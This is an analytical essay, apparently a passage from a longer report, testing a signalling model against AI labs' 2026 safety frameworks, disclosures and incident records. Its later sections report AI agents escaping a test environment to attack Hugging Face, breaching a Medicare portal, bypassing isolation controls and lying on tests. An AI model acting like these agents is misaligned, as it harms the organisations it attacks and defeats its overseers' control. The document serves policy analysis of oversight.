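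Receivers also need to care mainly about a lab's type. A hospital buying an AI system wants to know that somebody has tested it properly, and has little reason to care whether the tests were cheap. If all receivers thought like the hospital, insider status would be worthless and the high-cost lab would have no reason to seek it.

Incidents also do more direct damage than the model allows. In Heinsalu's model, scandals matter only as evidence, but the UK institute's tests affected real organisations, and an injured organisation can demand compensation whatever the lab's type. Slowing down is also expensive for a company in a race, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents.

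In the worked example, the pattern ends if direct harm exceeds a twentieth of the best yearly reward, which a lab with a perfect reputation earns in about 18 days. A lab could easily lose more than this to slower training, legal fees and compensation, so this failure alone would probably end the pattern.

### Whether a lab's type lasts, and whether the lab knows it

Patell and Guest's worry that types can change applies to companies at least as much as to states. A lab can lose its best safety researchers in a few months or face a new competitor. It can also change its safety framework, as Anthropic did.

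AI is also changing the cost of safety work. Claude reviewed 9.2 million records for Anthropic, more than any team of people could have read in the time available. If every lab can use tools like this, safety work may cost high-cost labs less, and the gap between them and low-cost labs may shrink. But a faster race raises the cost of each extra week of testing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing AI twice as quickly as it did a year ago.

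It is hard to say how this affects the reversal. Slow changes might not disrupt the early phase much, since it lasts only a few months in the worked example, but insider and tainted reputations could no longer last forever.

A lab surely knows more about its own costs than outsiders do, but perhaps not much more. It knows what it spends on staff and computing but not how many incidents that spending prevents, and its type in the model depends on the cost of each incident prevented. METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence on how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one that had happened months earlier.

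The theory may only need labs to have a rough idea of their own safety costs. A lab that thinks its costs are probably high still has private information and would still expect to do badly under scrutiny. The reversal would disappear only if labs knew almost nothing about their costs.

### Publishing incidents at will

Heinsalu assumes that senders cannot cause incidents, but a lab does not have to cause one, because its records may already contain a few that nobody else knows about. The lab cannot control when some incidents become public, since victims notice break-ins and the UK institute publishes its own findings, but it largely chooses when to disclose the others. Laws that require incident reports limit this choice but don't remove it, because a lab still decides how hard to look for incidents.

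This is a serious problem for the reversal. The low-cost lab in the worked example would give up a lot to have an early incident to publish, so it would hardly wait if it could publish one without giving up anything. The pattern would then disappear, unless low-cost labs also had a slight reason to avoid scrutiny.

Some readers treat a lab's disclosure of bad news as a good sign. In August, Anthropic admitted to several lapses in its risk report, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources worked without monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the alarming disclosures as a "moderately positive update" about Anthropic, provided that the company had not left out something worse.

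This resembles the reversal, but Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for choosing to disclose its failures. Receivers in Heinsalu's model give credit for the failure itself, because they expect a high-cost sender to have made more effort to avoid it. If a newspaper had exposed the same lapses, Mowshowitz would have lost his reason for thinking better of Anthropic, but Heinsalu's receivers would have responded the same way.

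### Whether scrutiny follows an incident

Something like a scrutiny phase followed the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company changed its practices within a month and planned an independent review by METR. It also raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

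In Heinsalu's model, a low-cost lab should do more after an early incident, while a high-cost lab should give up. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported doing more. Both might be low-cost, the model might be wrong about high-cost labs, or one of the labs might have announced more than it did. A lab that had given up would also be unlikely to announce it.

The events do not fit the sequence of phases very well either. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases on 30 July, and the UK institute published another case five days later. According to the model, a second incident under scrutiny should ruin a lab's reputation, but METR still called Anthropic's risk low in October. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the institute had probably finished its tests before Anthropic's announcement. Its report therefore revealed little about how hard Anthropic worked under scrutiny.

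Scrutiny also has a narrower meaning in Heinsalu's model than in everyday speech. After a scandal, voters start to expect hard work from the benevolent type, which makes another scandal damning, but they don't investigate the politician more closely. Real scrutiny brings inspectors, who may see effort directly and leave less to infer from incidents.

A lab can also weaken real scrutiny. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review but did not use it. If a lab can choose its inspectors and edit what they publish, a high-cost lab has less to fear from an incident and less reason to work to avoid one. Government bodies and courts are harder for a lab to influence, so their scrutiny is closer to what the reversal requires.

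### When safety work is worth doing anyway

In Heinsalu's model, a politician gains only a better reputation from obeying the law, but a lab that does safety work also avoids lawsuits and break-ins and gets models that follow instructions. The faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market would have annoyed even customers who had never thought about AI risk.

Suppose a year of full effort also brings each lab a direct benefit of 0.15 in the worked example. Full effort costs the low-cost lab only 0.1, so that lab now makes full effort whatever receivers believe and whether or not anyone notices. An incident can never improve a lab's reputation, because receivers never expect more effort from the high-cost lab than from the low-cost one. The benefit also cuts the high-cost lab's net cost from 0.995 to 0.845, which is too low to make it abandon effort under scrutiny.

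The reversal therefore depends on low-cost labs doing safety work only to impress observers. If they have other reasons to do it, incidents are evidence against a lab at every stage, or uninformative if both types work equally hard. This is probably the most damaging failure, because it does not depend on the details of any one incident or disclosure. The model avoids it only if the direct benefit of safety work is smaller than even the low-cost lab's costs. That might be true of work against remote dangers, such as a future model escaping control, which may do little for this year's products.

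### Why nobody can rank labs by type

Applying the model to a particular company would require knowing what each unit of safety effort costs it, which nobody outside the labs observes. Rankings like the Future of Life Institute's grade what labs do and publish, but don't measure how much it cost them.

Delays also do not show whether a lab's safety costs are high or low. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, but it might have been more careful, or its model might have been harder to make safe. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its warning, but it might have cut its tests short or had better tools.

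Amodei and Calvin argued about how much Anthropic had given up for safety, but a lab's total sacrifice is its effort multiplied by the cost of each unit. A lab that makes 4 units of effort at a cost of 1 each gives up as much as a lab that makes 2 units at a cost of 2 each. As in Jeitschko and Normann's experiment, the sender that sacrifices more may be making less effort. So a lab that truthfully describes its safety work as very expensive might be doing a lot of it, or might just be doing it inefficiently.

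An embedded evaluator could record the staff hours and computing power used for each test and each fix. With the same records from several labs, researchers could begin to estimate which labs find safety work expensive. These figures would also interest competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for removing so much of METR's evidence in November.

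## How the meaning of developers' disclosures has changed since 2023

Outsiders can ask whether a disclosure tells them as much as it did when labs first published one, even if they don't know what safety work costs each lab. A disclosure's meaning can change because every lab starts to publish one, a lab rewrites the promise in it, it becomes cheaper to produce, or readers start to draw the opposite conclusion from it. Only the last of these would be a reversal like Heinsalu's.

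### When every lab publishes a framework

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to adopt stricter safeguards, or pause until it had them, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

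While publication was voluntary, a framework's existence could help distinguish low-cost labs from high-cost ones. Suppose 80% of low-cost labs and 40% of high-cost labs published one. Publishing then doubled the odds that a lab was low-cost, and not publishing cut those odds by two-thirds. If every lab publishes, the odds don't change.

The law is pushing the largest developers towards that point. California's SB 53 has required them to write, publish and follow a framework since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer without a published framework will then be breaking the law, which would be alarming but should be rare.

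Anthropic wanted its practices to spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is good for safety, but a practice stops being evidence about the lab that started it once rivals copy it.

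The frameworks still differ in content. METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities and eight gave conditions for halting development.

Legal duties may narrow these differences too, because a lab that promises more has more ways to break the law. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. OpenAI published its own legal document in May 2026 and says its older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

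A company can have innocent reasons to keep two documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the catastrophic risks the company considers most important, and laws define such risks in their own ways. But the arrangement puts the more detailed promises in the document that nobody can enforce.

In 2028, Illinois will become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could show which labs keep their promises, which readers cannot tell from a framework alone. But they could also mislead, because a lab that promises five kinds of test and runs four would fail, while a lab that promises two and runs both would pass. Gallagher makes a similar objection to auditing Anthropic against its thinner document. In the chemical industry, outside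 certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Audits would be more informative if auditors also published which tests each lab ran.

### When the promise changes

Developers can change the promises in a framework without changing its title. Anthropic lists its revisions in a change log at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February and September that year.

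| Revision | Weakened or dropped | Added or strengthened | Company's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Some protections may depend on other developers | Recommended security levels for each threshold | Some protections do little good unless the whole field adopts them |
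| Anthropic, March 2025 | Promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Threshold for help with state weapons programmes | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in tidy levels |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion as a tracked risk | More on misalignment in models used internally | Persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protection against sophisticated insiders at its current security level | None | Theft by insiders would add little to the risks this level covers |
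| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None of comparable size | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Manipulative models could change beliefs in high-stakes settings |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | Public goals, regular risk reports and some outside review | A lone pause could leave careless developers setting the pace |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports for all staff with regular clearance | Duty to disclose that it has redacted something | Some information was too sensitive to share so widely |

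OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, and five months later Google DeepMind added a similar risk, manipulation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reason entirely unconvincing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes OpenAI's new attention to misalignment but considers the sections on safeguards too vague to be much of a commitment.

All three companies have also made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). A conditional promise is weaker evidence about the lab that makes it, because a careless lab can make the same promise and later cite its rivals to justify weakening its safeguards.

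Anthropic's February 2026 revision was the biggest of these changes. The company explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise it, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly described the policy as a commitment. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions.

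Anthropic lost some trust but faced no legal penalty for dropping its promise to pause, so readers have reason to discount similar promises from every lab, including older promises.

Anthropic still promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard, but only if it could do so at a comparable or lower cost. A lab with higher safety costs could make the same promise and rarely have to act on it. Outsiders could not object, because they do not know either lab's costs.

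Strict promises can also make a lab's disclosures harder to believe. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, a lab that must slow down if its model crosses a threshold has a motive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. A softer promise weakens that motive, which makes the lab's conclusion more believable, but the conclusion then has less effect on what the lab does.

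Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example. In February 2026, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April the company clarified that this meant doubling progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose progress would have fallen from 100 units a year to 50 without AI tools, but the tools kept it at 100. AI would have doubled progress, but the threshold would not be met.

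On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A system card dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

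Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically sped up AI research would have required stronger safeguards or a pause. Under the July 2026 version, the main firm consequences are an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report and some commitments that depend on competitors. The announcement that Anthropic had met its threshold therefore committed the company to much less than it would have a year earlier.

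On 30 November, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Halting releases is better evidence of safety effort than promising to halt them, because the lab gives up revenue immediately. But it is a smaller step than halting development, which the old policy could have required.

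The company has also kept some of its newer, non-binding promises. It finished an automated system for attacking its safeguards almost three months before its public deadline, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Dated goals like this one are easier for outsiders to track than thresholds, although Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them.

A lab can also change a promise by reinterpreting it. Gallagher describes three cases:

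- In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that it rated "High" for hacking ability. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level, but OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and argued that they applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.
- In the same month, Google released an update that more than doubled its predecessor's score on a reasoning test, from 31.1% to 84.6%. Its framework required new evaluations after a material improvement. Google first pointed to those of the older model, then mentioned additional ones when Gallagher's organisation asked again.
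- In August 2025, xAI set a rule against deploying models that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the rule did not cover a coding model.

OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking abilities in August 2026 in order to be transparent, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It resolved a doubt in favour of restrictions, a more cautious interpretation of its framework than in February, when it had resolved a doubt in favour of releasing a model under a framework with the same name.

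### When reports become cheaper to write

A long, careful safety report used to be evidence of many hours of skilled work, but AI can now produce much of the text. Two economic models from 2026 describe what happens to signalling when people can buy output that looks like their own work.

*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) studies workers whose early work both shows their ability and builds their skills. They can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and employers cannot tell the difference. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), senders can also provide evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial.

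As a simplified example, suppose a lab gains 10 if readers are sure it is low-cost. Each unit of a report costs a low-cost lab 1 to write and a high-cost lab 2. The report must be long enough that a high-cost lab would not gain by copying it. Hard evidence, such as giving outside testers full access, costs a low-cost lab 0.2 per unit and a high-cost lab 1.

| What labs can use | Report length needed | Low-cost lab's total cost | What it has left |
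|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own writing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI text at 1.25 a unit | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| AI text at 0.5 a unit | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| AI text at 0.5, and up to 6 units of hard evidence | 8 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| AI text at 0.5, and up to 10 units of hard evidence | 0 | 2 | 8 |

At a price of 1.25, AI text is attractive only to the high-cost lab. The low-cost lab still writes its own report, but has to write more to deter the high-cost lab from imitating it. This matches Cetemen and Ozdenoren's finding that the most able workers buy nothing and may work harder than before. At 0.5, both labs would buy all their text, so their costs would no longer differ. The report would be four times as long as it was without AI, and the low-cost lab would gain nothing by proving its type.

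Hard evidence lets receivers tell able senders from weaker ones again. In Vaccari's model, able senders prove themselves at low cost by using as much hard evidence as they can and adding written work only if that isn't enough. But if a single company sells the AI, more checking can leave receivers learning less, because the company may respond by serving weaker senders instead of stronger ones.

That result depends on how an outside company prices its AI, so it does not carry over easily to labs that build their own. The lab with the best model may be able to write the longest report most cheaply, whatever its safety costs, in which case report length would reflect the quality of a lab's AI more than its care about safety.

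In the models, bought output also substitutes for effort, but AI can do some of the safety work itself. If a lab uses AI to search millions of records for incidents, the search is real even if AI also writes it up. Readers should therefore give less weight to a disclosure's length and polish, and more to results that an outside team can reproduce.

Evidence of this change comes from hiring. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a study by Cui and colleagues, who estimated that the link between the quality of a cover letter and getting a callback halved after an AI writing tool arrived. Employers gave more weight to work histories. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers now discount system cards in the same way. Labs have begun to give outside evaluators more access, but the critics who wanted this were mainly worried about labs assessing their own work, which was a problem before AI could write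 the reports.

### Whether candour counts for or against a lab

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 are the best available test of whether readers' conclusions have reversed. In July, about 700 of its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

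California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

Part of the case is about the attack itself. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state could have made this argument even if OpenAI had published nothing.

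The rest is about what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. It also calls OpenAI's statements about the attack "self-serving". These complaints concern false reassurance and missing information, so they do not show that California punished OpenAI for being candid.

They do not show that candour helped, either. The state sued even though OpenAI had already published a report and a series of cases. In its admissions to investigators, OpenAI also gave the state a figure that made the public record look incomplete. A lab's lawyers might conclude that it should either disclose everything or write down less. One lawsuit is not enough evidence to tell which would have served OpenAI better.

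The Australian government's response is also hard to interpret. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The harm alone does not seem to explain such a strong reaction, but it is unclear from the remark whether the prime minister was objecting to the breach, the delay, or both.

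There is even less evidence about customers. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customers' models or data. This account of the damage doesn't show whether OpenAI's report made anyone trust the company more. Among commentators, Mowshowitz most clearly credited a developer for candour when he took Anthropic's alarming risk report as a moderately good sign.

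California and Australia treated the incidents as bad news from the start, and when readers gave developers credit, it was for deciding to publish. None of this resembles Heinsalu's reversal, in which receivers think better of a sender because an early incident happened.

After the lawsuit, it is safer to treat a lab's published count of incidents as a minimum. Someone who assumed that OpenAI published everything would have counted 27 incidents, but the alleged total was at least three times as high. If another lab disclosed as small a share, its 4 published incidents could mean 12 or more. Labs search and publish differently, though, so multiplying every count by three would be wrong.

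If readers began to distrust a lab that reports no incidents, because they thought it could not have looked very hard, that would be the closest thing to a reversal in what disclosures mean. Such distrust would be reasonable after the events of 2026, but there is no clear sign that regulators or customers have started to show it.

Reporting laws will also make candour harder to recognise. SB 53 requires labs to report certain incidents within 15 days, and the RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. A lab that reports on time will only be obeying the law, while a late report will count against it.

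### What the indices can show

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and safety. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025.

The 2025 edition introduced new questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the 18-point fall after 2024 does not show that the same companies became less open by that much. For example, if three companies scoring 20 join ten that average 58, the average drops to 49 without anyone disclosing less. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret, because the researchers gathered public information themselves in 2023 but asked companies to submit reports in 2024, which prompted some to disclose things for the first time.

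The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades. Anthropic received the highest grade in December 2024 (C) and July 2025 (C+). It received another C+ in December 2025 and ranked first again in July 2026. Over those four editions, the number of companies graded grew from six to nine. The institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 in the second edition, raised it to 35 in the third, and changed some of the expert graders. A small change in a company's grade could therefore result from changes in the company, the indicators or the graders.

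Comparing companies within one edition is safer. But neither index measures what regulators, customers or recruits conclude from what labs publish, so a disclosure could lose all its value as evidence even if every lab's score went up.

### Which changes the record supports

The best-documented changes are that frameworks have become universal among large developers and that labs have rewritten their promises, because the laws and the revisions all have dates. The rewriting matters more for now because readers have to compare versions to notice that a threshold's meaning has changed, while anyone can see that a framework has become compulsory.

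Long reports are probably weaker evidence too now that writing takes less effort, but the support for this comes from theory and from hiring. The record does not support the claim that the meaning of disclosures has reversed. People who learned of OpenAI's incidents mostly thought worse of the company, as the standard theory would predict, and learning that its public list was incomplete gave them another reason to.
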